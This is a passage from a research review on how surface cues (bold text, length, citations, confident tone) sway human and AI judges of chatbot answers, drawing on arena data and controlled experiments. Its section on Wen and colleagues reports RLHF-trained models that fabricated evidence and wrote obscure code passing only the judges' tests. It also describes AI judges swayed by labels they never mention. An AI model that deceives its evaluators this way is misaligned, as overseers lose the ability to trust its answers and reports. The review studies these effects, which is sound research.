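| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

To readers used to percentages, odds make these effects look larger than they are. If two answers would otherwise split the votes evenly, raising one answer's odds by 19% gives it a win rate of 54%, and raising them by 11% gives it about 53%. The last column uses fewer votes (127,092) because some answers lacked a language measure.

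Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because formatting features tend to appear together and in long answers. The figure for bold text therefore does not measure the effect of bolding a few phrases in an existing answer. When the researchers did not control for which model wrote each answer, bold text seemed to raise the odds of winning by 29%. Much of that difference arises because some models win more often and also use more bold text.

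Presentation also adds little to predictions of individual votes. Using model identity and formatting, the formula predicted 63.5% of the votes correctly. Adding length and all the language measures raised this to 64.2%. The researchers tested the formula on the same votes they used to estimate its weights, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

Vocabulary variety is hard to classify as a cue or as quality. Readers cannot see it at a glance, but it might make an answer sound more expert to someone reading for tone. It could also mean that the answer contains more specific information. The estimate remained positive when the researchers removed function words such as articles, and when they excluded capitalized words to roughly filter out names. They avoid calling the measure "richness" because technical terms can raise it.

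Length matters more when answers are short. A one-unit difference in length raised the odds of winning by 45% among shorter answers but by only 6% among longer ones. Short answers may often leave out something the visitor needs, which would explain the pattern. But visitors who use length as a rule of thumb could also produce it, since 200 extra tokens are easier to notice beside a short answer than beside a very long one.

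Reactions to code blocks suggest more clearly that voters reward formatting when it is useful. Code blocks raised an answer's odds of winning by 13% for programming questions and lowered them by 6% for writing tasks. Voters who took code blocks as a sign of competence would reward them in both. This contrast is only suggestive, because the researchers sorted questions into tasks by keyword, a method they have not validated, and about a third of the questions fit no category.

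The estimate for bold text was positive in all 14 subjects, from +15% for education to +64% for politics and government. The smaller subjects have wide margins of error, and the order of the subjects may be partly due to chance.

### Adjusted rankings and capability tests

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's website applies style control by default. On its live leaderboard in July 2026, the control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

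The adjusted order may look more sensible to anyone who already believes GPT-5.3 is the better model, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability tests that do not depend on arena votes. If voters' taste for formatting were only a bias, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to the test results.

Adjusting the arena ranking for formatting slightly lowered its agreement with all seven tests, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it with six. The broadest comparison covered 38 models and used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure from the research organization Epoch AI. The unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation fell to 0.703 with the formatting adjustment and to 0.635 with all three adjustments.

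None of the changes from the formatting adjustment is statistically conclusive. For the Epoch index, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.079 to a rise of 0.054, which is consistent with a small improvement but not a large one. For the other tests, the researchers could match between 10 and 32 models, and most of the intervals are much wider. The Epoch comparison doesn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it cannot show whether the most striking changes on the live leaderboard were improvements.

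The tests also measure a narrower kind of quality than voters judge. They mostly cover science, mathematics, programming and puzzles, while many visitors ask about health, cooking or the law. An adjusted ranking could be fairer to everyday answers without agreeing more closely with a mathematics test. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an adjusted ranking as the true one. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

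Models that used more bold text, lists and headers on average also tended to have higher unadjusted ratings (a correlation of 0.60). Stronger models may format more because clear structure is part of a good answer, or models that format heavily may have high ratings because voters like formatting. We can't tell which from the ratings, because they come from the same votes.

### Votes after one question and after several

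Compar:IA's records allow the closest thing to an interaction test in arena votes because they show how many questions a visitor asked before voting. About 89% of votes came after one question. Zilinskas and colleagues let each feature's weight differ between these votes and the rest. The table gives the results with all features included.

| Feature | Vote after one question | Vote after several | Reliable difference? |
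|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +15.8% | +3.1% | Yes |
| Headers | +8.6% | +3.5% | Yes |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% | No |
| Vocabulary variety | +16.2% | +13.7% | No |

In longer conversations, bold text and headers, which visitors can see without reading, lost most of their effect on votes, while vocabulary variety, which visitors notice only by reading, lost little. The two theories of persuasion would predict a similar pattern if visitors who ask more questions also read the answers more carefully. Controlling for the topic of the conversation hardly changed the results.

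Other details fit less well. Length is the cue with the most direct laboratory support, but its weight did not reliably change. In a simpler analysis of formatting alone, the weight of emoji rose from 2.4% to 6.0%, although emoji are as easy to see as bold text. The study also has no measure of quality apart from the votes, so it can show that a cue's weight fell but not that correctness began to count for more.

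Part of the decline may come from how the researchers counted formatting, which they totaled across all the answers a visitor had seen. Ten extra bold phrases are less noticeable spread over four answers than in one, so the same count may influence the vote less. Vocabulary variety is a rate and does not accumulate this way. Length does accumulate, but it lost less weight than bold text, which suggests that counting does not explain the whole decline.

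A larger obstacle is that visitors decide for themselves whether to continue. If a tidy first answer wins over some visitors, who then vote and leave, the ones who ask another question will be those the formatting did not sway. Bold text would then have less effect on votes in longer conversations even if nobody read more carefully as the conversation went on. People who continue may also have harder problems, be more patient, or be dissatisfied with both answers.

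Both the visitor and the answers change as a conversation gets longer. In its 2025 data, LMArena found that Google's Gemini models won less often when visitors voted again later in the same chat, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. By then, the models were continuing a conversation that other models had helped to write. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline was much smaller when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. Visitors who vote late in a conversation are therefore judging a different task, and differences in how they vote need not reflect how closely they read.

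Zilinskas and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they call signalling. Headings and emphasis may help readers find the important parts of an answer, especially when readers know little else about the two models. They cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which such signals improved learning and reduced the mental effort people reported. On this account, bold text can help readers scrutinize an answer. They add that the studies concerned teaching materials, and that readers' prior knowledge did not change the size of the effect.

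To test which explanation is right, they propose an experiment in which an arena shows the same content with or without organizing cues, at random. If signalling explains the pattern, adding the cues should change votes cast after one question more than votes cast after several. They also want to collect reading-time and scrolling data, which could show whether the cues direct attention.

This design would show whether formatting changes votes, but visitors would still choose how long to talk. To test whether more conversation weakens the effect, an arena would also have to randomly assign some visitors to vote after the first answer and others after the third. Many would probably leave before the third answer, and those who stayed might differ from those who left.

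### Citations that do not support the claim

Voters comparing AI search tools can see at once how many sources an answer cites, but checking those sources takes effort. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes between models that search the web before answering and cite their sources. Answers with more citations won more often, and a one-unit difference in the number of citations had a weight of 0.209, which raises the odds of winning by about 23%. Longer answers also won more often, with a weight of 0.334, but length mattered only about half as much for simple factual questions.

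The researchers then took about 800 conversations and used a language model to compare each cited page with the claim it was supposed to support. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, and citations to pages unrelated to the claim had nearly the same weight, 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, though a reader who followed the links should have counted them against the answer.

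Voters seem to have rewarded citations whether or not they supported the claim, which is the most direct sign in arena votes that people do not check them. Some of the irrelevant citations were close calls, where the source was tangentially related or the claim differed subtly from the cited page. A voter would have had to open the page and read it to notice.

The evidence is still correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. An answer with irrelevant citations can still be correct, and voters who knew the subject may have preferred such answers for that reason. More citations can also reflect more thorough research. One search model won 63.9% of its contests when set to retrieve a lot of web material and 57.6% when set to retrieve less, and models that retrieve more also cite more. The citation check used a small sample, and a language model did the checking.

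Answers that cited Wikipedia lost slightly more often, while those that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media won slightly more often. The researchers read some of the losing answers and found Wikipedia articles that were too broad for the question or out of date on recent events. Some voters may have looked at which sources an answer cited without checking what the sources said.

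### Random votes and votes that follow a cue

A careless voter may click at random instead of following a cue. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by replacing a share of 55,000 released Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models with random ones. They treated the original ranking as correct and recalculated the places of three models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th place, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st.

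The size of these shifts reflects the ranking as much as the voters, because the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes and each place depended on few contests. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%. Random votes favor no model, so reversals like this are probably due to chance and would matter less with more votes for each model.

Unlike random votes, votes that follow a surface cue do not cancel out. Suppose that careful voters prefer the better of two models 60% of the time (an invented figure). If 10% of all votes are random, the better model's share falls to 59%. If 10% of voters always choose the other model because its answers look better, the better model's share falls to 54%, and it loses its majority once such voters exceed about 17%. With enough votes, the better model would keep its majority against any share of random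 voters below 100%.

Disagreement among voters is not enough to identify which problem an arena has, because attentive people disagree too. Among the four students to whom Zhao and colleagues gave unlimited time, kappa ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27. The students rated separate qualities of the answers instead of picking an overall winner, so these values do not apply directly to arena votes.

Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at each user's overall ranking of models, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This might catch someone who clicks at random, but it would miss a voter who always prefers the longer answer, as would the arena's own comparison with past votes.

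Real votes are clearly not all random. In a check of 100 Search Arena votes, three experts agreed with the voter's choice 68% of the time when both named a winner, compared with 50% expected by chance. But the share of random votes could still be anywhere from zero to almost two-thirds, depending on whether careful voters would agree with the experts only about 68% of the time or always.

The influence of presentation also appears to last. LMArena found the style weights "fairly stable" between April and July 2025, a period in which the arena launched a redesigned website. A widely shared rule of thumb could explain this stability, but so could a lasting view that structured and complete answers are more useful.

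### Surge AI's count of wrong votes

Surge AI disagreed with 52% of 500 arena votes and takes this as evidence that voters reward looks over truth, though it has a commercial interest in the answer. That rate matches random choice only if every voter picked a winner.

However, arena voters can also choose a tie or reject both answers, and they did so in about 36% of Chatbot Arena's votes from 2023 and 2024. If Surge AI's graders had chosen at random among all four options, in the same proportions as the voters, they would have agreed with the voters only about 27% of the time. Their actual agreement of 48% would then be well above chance. Surge AI does not say how it selected the votes, who graded them or how it counted ties, so the 48% could be either no better than chance or well above it.

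Even if the 52% figure were reliable, it would not show why the voters were wrong. To show that, Surge AI would have to report how often the longer or more formatted answer won, both in the votes it disputed and in the votes it accepted. If length or formatting misled voters, such answers should have won more often in the disputed votes. The company says only in general terms that length, bold headers and emoji raise a model's rank.

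The estimates from Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA support the direction of that claim but not its size. On both sites, longer and more heavily formatted answers won more often, but a typical difference in a single feature changed the win rate in an otherwise even contest by only a few percentage points. Effects this small do not show that voters ignore correctness. Voters may still ignore it when they cannot recognize an error, and averages over all questions would hide this.

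### Voters who reject both answers

Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The same researchers ran the Compar:IA study of stored answers. This time they used only pairs of models whose versions did not change, so any change in the verdicts would have to come from the voters, their questions or the website.

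For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. It rose for all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose among individual voters followed over time, whom the researchers identified by a code derived from the network address. Voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions hardly changed the trend.

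When voters picked a winner in 2024, however, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend. The 95% interval for the change over those seven months runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.9 points. If voters had become more careless and clicked at random more often, this share should have drifted toward half.

Chen and colleagues offer two reasons why the same answers might seem worse. Voters may demand more because they have become used to better models, or they may read more closely and notice more flaws. The votes alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Voters who had already cast at least ten votes were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month, which fits either explanation.

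Voters may have begun to read more closely even though their choices between answers stayed steady. Giving more weight to quality should make the better model win more often, but Chen and colleagues define the stronger model by the votes themselves. If some models owed their high ratings partly to presentation, more careful voters would sometimes have turned against them, and these losses could have cancelled out the stronger models' gains elsewhere.

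Having a higher standard for an acceptable answer is also different from having a higher sufficiency threshold, which in the heuristic-systematic model is how confident a person wants to be in a judgment. A visitor can expect excellent answers and still decide at a glance that neither is good enough.

The drift was similar enough across models that Chen and colleagues could largely remove it. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise from 1.4 points a month to 0.2. Developers who train models on labels such as "acceptable" would need a similar correction, because a label from 2023 reflects a lower standard than one from 2024. The researchers propose giving voters answers with known flaws to distinguish higher expectations from closer reading.

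## Experiments with judges of AI answers whose errors are known

Researchers who analyze arena votes usually do not know which answers were correct. Since 2023, others have run experiments where they knew, because they had planted errors, checked the answers themselves or used questions with established solutions. This let them observe what judges do when the worse answer looks better.

Most of these experiments tested all the human judges under the same conditions. They can show that a cue outweighs correctness, but testing the interaction also requires comparing judges with more and less motivation or ability.

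### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, following style instructions that the judges did not see. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain tone, as if the model did not know the topic, another for an authoritative and persuasive tone, and two more for simple and complex language.

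Three groups of crowdworkers from the online platform Prolific judged 1,500 texts. The first marked whether each text contained particular kinds of error, such as false claims or misstatements of the source. The second rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and the third rated how assertive and complex the texts were. Because the models' instructions might also change how many errors they made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

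The crowdworkers found fewer false claims and misstatements than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive texts and narrower for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more false claims in the cautious texts than in those written without instructions about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

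Because Hosking and colleagues controlled the tone of the answers, this is better evidence of a cue effect than a correlation in arena votes. However, they were testing their own hypothesis, and they concede their annotations are not strictly unbiased. People who know a subject often sound surer of it, so trusting a confident speaker is a reasonable rule that fails when a hidden instruction sets the tone. Complex language had no such effect on the crowdworkers' error counts.

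In an earlier part of the study, the researchers slipped in answers to a different question as an attention check. Crowdworkers rated these misplaced answers lower more than 97% of the time, so most crowdworkers were paying attention. But noticing that an answer is off topic takes much less effort than checking its facts. The crowdworkers also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although moving an answer to another question does not make its claims false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form an overall impression and let it influence the separate ratings. If so, a separate accuracy score will partly reflect that overall impression.

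The researchers also estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while false claims and misstatements of the source lowered it much less. Crowdworkers marked the errors and missed many of them, which alone would weaken the measured link between errors and scores, so this result does not show that people consider accuracy unimportant.

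### Length against correctness

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used answers with planted errors. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and the researchers edited them by hand. The versions were about 100 or 50 words long and contained no errors, one minor factual error, about three minor factual errors, about three major ones, spelling mistakes or grammatical mistakes. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. One major error was the advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

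On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 377 workers saw two versions side by side and chose the better one or a tie. To make sure they read the answers, the researchers made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. An average reader covers about 80 words in that time, less than half of two 100-word answers. GPT-4 and Claude-1, a model from Anthropic, judged the same pairs.

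Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The table converts their ratings into the expected share of contests won by the first answer, counting a tie as half.

| Contest | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer against long answer with major errors | 59% | 97% | 88% |
| Long correct answer against short correct answer | 67% | 90% | 82% |
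| Short correct answer against long answer with major errors | 42% | 79% | 60% |
| Short correct answer against long answer with minor errors | 41% | 35% | 32% |

Crowdworkers preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one. The extra length raised an answer's Elo rating from crowdworkers by 121 points, and the absence of major errors raised it by only 66. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 386 and 621 points. The crowdworkers and GPT-4 judged the same answers, so their ratings show that the crowdworkers gave length more weight relative to errors than GPT-4 did. In a smaller sample of choices, 20 experts also gave major errors more weight than the crowdworkers did.

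The crowdworkers' ratings all lie fairly close to the starting value of 1,000, which suggests that some workers chose more or less at random. But random choices would shrink both figures in the same proportion, so they cannot explain why length counted for more than major errors.

These results do not show that length was only a cue. A 100-word answer has room for more useful advice than a 50-word one, and the AI judges were instructed to consider the level of detail. The paper's summary says that judges prefer factual errors to bad grammar, but the evidence for this is weak for crowdworkers. Long answers with major factual errors had 1,025 points and long answers with grammatical mistakes had 1,015, so the answers with factual errors would win only 51% of contests between the two.

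Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the crowdworkers gave short correct answers and short answers with major errors almost the same score, 963 and 955 points. Wood and colleagues' students changed their opinions in response to length, but could still recognize the better-supported message when asked directly. The crowdworkers apparently could not recognize the more accurate answers when asked directly, or did not try.

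The length of an explanation is easier to interpret when it accompanies a single answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports three experiments in which people rated their confidence that a language model's answer was correct. The researchers varied the length of the explanation and whether it said that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Confident wording raised people's confidence in all three. Longer explanations also raised it, but did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

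Suppose that readers who see short explanations are 70% confident in correct answers and 60% confident in wrong ones, and that a longer explanation adds ten points to both (the figures are invented). Readers would distinguish right from wrong equally well whether all the explanations were short or all were long. But they would be just as confident in a wrong answer with a long explanation as in a correct answer with a short one, so a rater choosing between those two would do no better than chance.

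### Time spent and errors found

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports almost no relationship between time and accuracy among people who checked claims with the help of a model's explanations, retrieved passages or both. If hurry caused their mistakes, people who took longer should have made fewer, but the correlation was only 0.099, so time accounted for about 1% of the variation in accuracy. Among those who saw only an explanation, the correlation was −0.54, so slower work tended to be less accurate.

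Extra time may still help. Hard claims take longer and produce more mistakes, and people who are lost may read a passage several times. Only an experiment that randomly assigns time limits can separate these effects from the effect of time itself. People who had help were also overconfident, with an average confidence above 0.6 out of 1 even when their verdicts were wrong.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues report in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) that three evaluators relied more on surface cues as their tasks became denser. The evaluators judged chatbot answers in three rounds, and the questions in the last round referred to things that did not exist. Google's Gemini described the outcomes of a Brussels summit that had never taken place and supported its account with credible sources on related topics. The evaluators all belonged to the research team, and the questions and rating forms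 changed in every round, so the study cannot show that density caused the increase.

### Judges who earned more for being right

The most demanding of these experiments gave judges a financial incentive to be correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model more correct or only more convincing. In RLHF, developers train a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly.

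The experiments used two tasks with known solutions. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests. There were 34 tests per program on average.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with its own reward model. They trained one reward model on 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena, and the other on judgments by people who had evaluated answers and arguments of this kind without a time limit. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated human checking. Judges in a pilot had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

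New judges then evaluated 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork and kept 35 after dropping those who did badly in a trial, especially those who simply agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students who knew Python. Judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question, $1.50 for any other verdict on one, and up to $9 for a correct verdict on a program.

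| Task and training signal | Wrong answers that judges approved | Verdicts that were wrong | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from arena votes | 46.7% before training, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 9.4 points |
| Reading, reward model from untimed judges | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 6.0 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 14.3 points |

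The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. Judges approved more answers because wrong ones had become more convincing. After one of the reading models was trained, judges were wrong about its answers more than half the time.

The judges worked at least as hard on the trained model's answers as on the original model's. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both. On programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's work and 540 on the original's, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's. Between 71% and 90% of judges gave more wrong verdicts after the model was trained, depending on the task and training signal.

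Under the payment rules for programs, a judge who was only guessing would earn $5 on average by claiming complete confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by admitting to being unsure. To maximize their pay, judges should therefore always have claimed complete confidence, yet the trained model mainly increased the number of wrong programs they approved with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against taking these confidence ratings literally. The rules still rewarded correct verdicts, but the judges evidently did not choose every answer to earn the most money.

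### Fabricated evidence and hidden flaws

By the usual signs, these judges were motivated, but the three-minute limit restricted their ability to evaluate the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which an average person needs almost 16 minutes to read. A judge could read about a fifth of a passage in the time allowed and had to search the rest for relevant sentences. The judges were therefore in the low-elaboration regime.

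The theories would then predict that cues such as length and layout mislead the judges. But when Wen and colleagues examined the answers and the judges' written reasons, much of what they found concerned content. The trained reading model invented evidence that sounded relevant, while the original model's inventions were sometimes nonsense. One wrong answer claimed that open access to research would increase publishers' funds and cited made-up figures on the economic benefits. A judge wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained model also picked out real sentences that seemed to support the wrong answer. Its arguments contained subtle causal errors but stayed consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

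Under Petty and Cacioppo's broad definition, a statistic about economic benefits is an argument. If the statistic is false, a reader who weighs it carefully can still reach the wrong conclusion, and may even find it more persuasive after closer attention. The reader needs to check the statistic, which takes time or outside knowledge.

The same statistic can also work as a cue if a judge merely notices that the answer contains numbers and quotations. Wen and colleagues' results cannot separate the two effects. An experimenter could do so by giving some judges enough time to read the whole passage, and by adding impressive but irrelevant numbers, which would also sway judges who only notice that numbers are present. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, and they leave judges of different ability to future work.

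Programs are a clearer example of content that passes a limited check. Judges often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, then wrote and ran a few tests. After training, the model's wrong programs had fewer of these obvious flaws and often passed every test the judges wrote. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 33% of the official tests but all three that the judge wrote. The original model's program passed 58%, but the judge found its mistake because the code was clearly laid out.

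In the heuristic-systematic model, the point at which people stop looking is called the sufficiency threshold. A judge who sees a program pass three tests may reach it after examining some of the content, but not enough.

An additional run supports the view that the training signal caused the change. Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were correct and tested them with judges on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved this time, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had after training on human-like approval. Because the training had rewarded only the choice of answer, judges on the reading task often found these models' explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure.

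Haste among the people whose choices train the reward model cannot be the whole problem either. The reward model trained on untimed judges' choices had about the same effect on approval of wrong answers as the one trained on arena votes. Careful people also make errors that a model can learn to exploit, so slower voting in arenas would not necessarily solve the problem. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two reward models were trained on different kinds of material.

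Both tasks were unusually hard to check, and the models were small by 2024 standards. The experiment shows what training on human approval can do, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a large commercial model.

### Defending an answer one rejected

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wenbin Wu, 2026; not the Wu of Wu and Aji) tested whether raters recognize their own choices. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers from a public set of training data. For half of the pairs, a new page then showed the chosen answer and asked for a reason. In four of these cases per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labeled as the one they had selected.

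Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu had language models sort the written reasons by the answer they referred to, and checked their work by hand:

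| What the participant wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Gave vague reasons that could fit either | 35.5% |

About a third of the reasons therefore described the answer the participant had actually chosen. Some of these participants may not have looked closely at the new page, and others may have noticed something odd and carried on. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants did not report 91% of the swaps, but they may have noticed some of these.

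Raters who missed a swap may still have read the answers carefully. In the exam experiment by Petty and colleagues, how much students remembered of a message had almost no relation to how much they agreed with it, and a rater can judge an answer on its merits and forget the details a minute later. Wu's participants also saw only one answer on the second page, and some of the pairs may have been similar, which could have made swaps harder to notice. In the original version of this experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps. Wu did not vary what was at stake or how much participants knew, so the study does not show whether more motivated or knowledgeable raters would have noticed more swaps.

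It does add to the evidence that raters' explanations are unreliable. A company that asks annotators to justify their choices may get fluent reasons for an answer the annotators rejected.

### How wrong labels change a reward model

Wu then trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from the same collection after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random share of them. One network had 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and the other had 2 billion. The table shows how much less often the smaller network preferred the answer that annotators had chosen, and how strongly reward scores rose with answer length in characters.

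| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy hardly changed until a large share of the labels was wrong, but the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers shrank much earlier, which a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss. That difference halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller network and 33% for the larger one.

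Reliance on length grew as the share of swapped labels rose to 30%. Wu describes a rise from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with 50% swapped, but the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only their order. The Pearson correlation at 50% was 0.15, about the same as with clean labels.

Randomly swapping labels cannot by itself teach a model to prefer length, because it weakens every pattern in the labels to a similar degree. If one answer is a point better on the Bradley–Terry scale, raters choose it 73% of the time. With 30% of the labels swapped, it wins only 59% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.37 points. A one-point advantage due to length would shrink by the same amount. The correlation probably grows because length is easier to learn than correctness and so survives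 noisy labels better, but Wu did not test this conjecture. At 50%, the labels contain no information about length or anything else, so any ranking the model still produces must come from the network itself or from chance.

The harm from wrong labels depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs whose answers scored closest nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the clearest difference left it largely intact. Tired or uninformed raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where mistakes do the most damage.

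To test such models in use, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let the reward models pick the best. The model trained on clean labels judged their choices. The model trained with half the labels swapped chose answers that were no better on average than answers picked at random, although it gave its choices steadily higher scores the more answers it could choose from. The clean model is an imperfect judge, since it also gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers.

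The two halves of Wu's paper are less connected than they seem. Companies store the choice a rater makes and nobody swaps it afterwards, so the 91% figure does not mean that even 10% of training labels are wrong. Wu's random swaps also probably understate the problem, because errors caused by cues point in the same direction.

Finished models show early signs of such learning. In the 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues, more assertive texts received higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model at the same rated quality. The models differed in many other ways, so Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. Wen and colleagues' comparison is stronger because they tested the same model before and after training.

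### AI judges and irrelevant labels

Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers, and these judges also respond to cues. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists biases that researchers have described in AI judges, including a preference for longer answers, majority opinions and answers that cite authorities, and a failure to notice logical fallacies.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, isolated the effect of labels. Six language models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added an invented label after each text, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", then swapped the labels and asked again. Because the texts stayed the same, any change of verdict had to come from the labels.

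The models usually favored the text labeled "new", "educated", "expert" or "human". For stories, swapping the date labels changed how often a model picked the first text by 9 to 71 percentage points, and swapping the education labels changed it by 8 to 74. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had only small and inconsistent effects, which, with 100 pairs, could be due to chance. The models rarely mentioned the labels when they explained their verdicts, and four of the six never mentioned the date labels on stories.

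A label can be sensible evidence, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown writer. This reasoning applies less to stories, since their date is a poor guide to quality, yet on average the labels had a somewhat larger effect on stories (23 points) than on factual answers (18). That resembles Chaiken and Maheswaran's result that a source's credibility sways careful readers when the arguments are ambiguous. A judge may also assume that information in a prompt is there for a reason. The six models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

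Wu also tried the swap on AI judges. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, he calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine of fifteen models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six did so in 4% to 33%. Some apparently relied on their written explanation to notice the error. Without it, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead reported the choice correctly but urged the models to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

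An AI judge does not get tired or bored, or rush to earn more per hour. If labels and length can sway it anyway, a human rater swayed by them did not necessarily lack motivation. But the same behavior can have different causes in people and machines. Language models learn from human writing, and often from human ratings, so they may have picked up their rules of thumb from people who were in a hurry.

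Still, a judge that follows a learned rule isn't necessarily careless, and it may drop the rule when the question changes. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 preferred a long answer with several minor errors to a short correct one about 65% of the time when it gave a single overall verdict. When asked only about accuracy, it preferred the short correct answer about 72% of the time.

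## Comparisons that raise raters' effort or expertise

The interaction test requires raters who differ in ability or motivation, so some researchers have compared experts with lay raters, and others have made people work harder on each judgment. Most of these comparisons measured only agreement, accuracy or changes in a ranking.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

MultiPref, a public dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), experts were people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that the raters came from Prolific. The experts therefore had more knowledge than the crowdworkers but were probably no more motivated.

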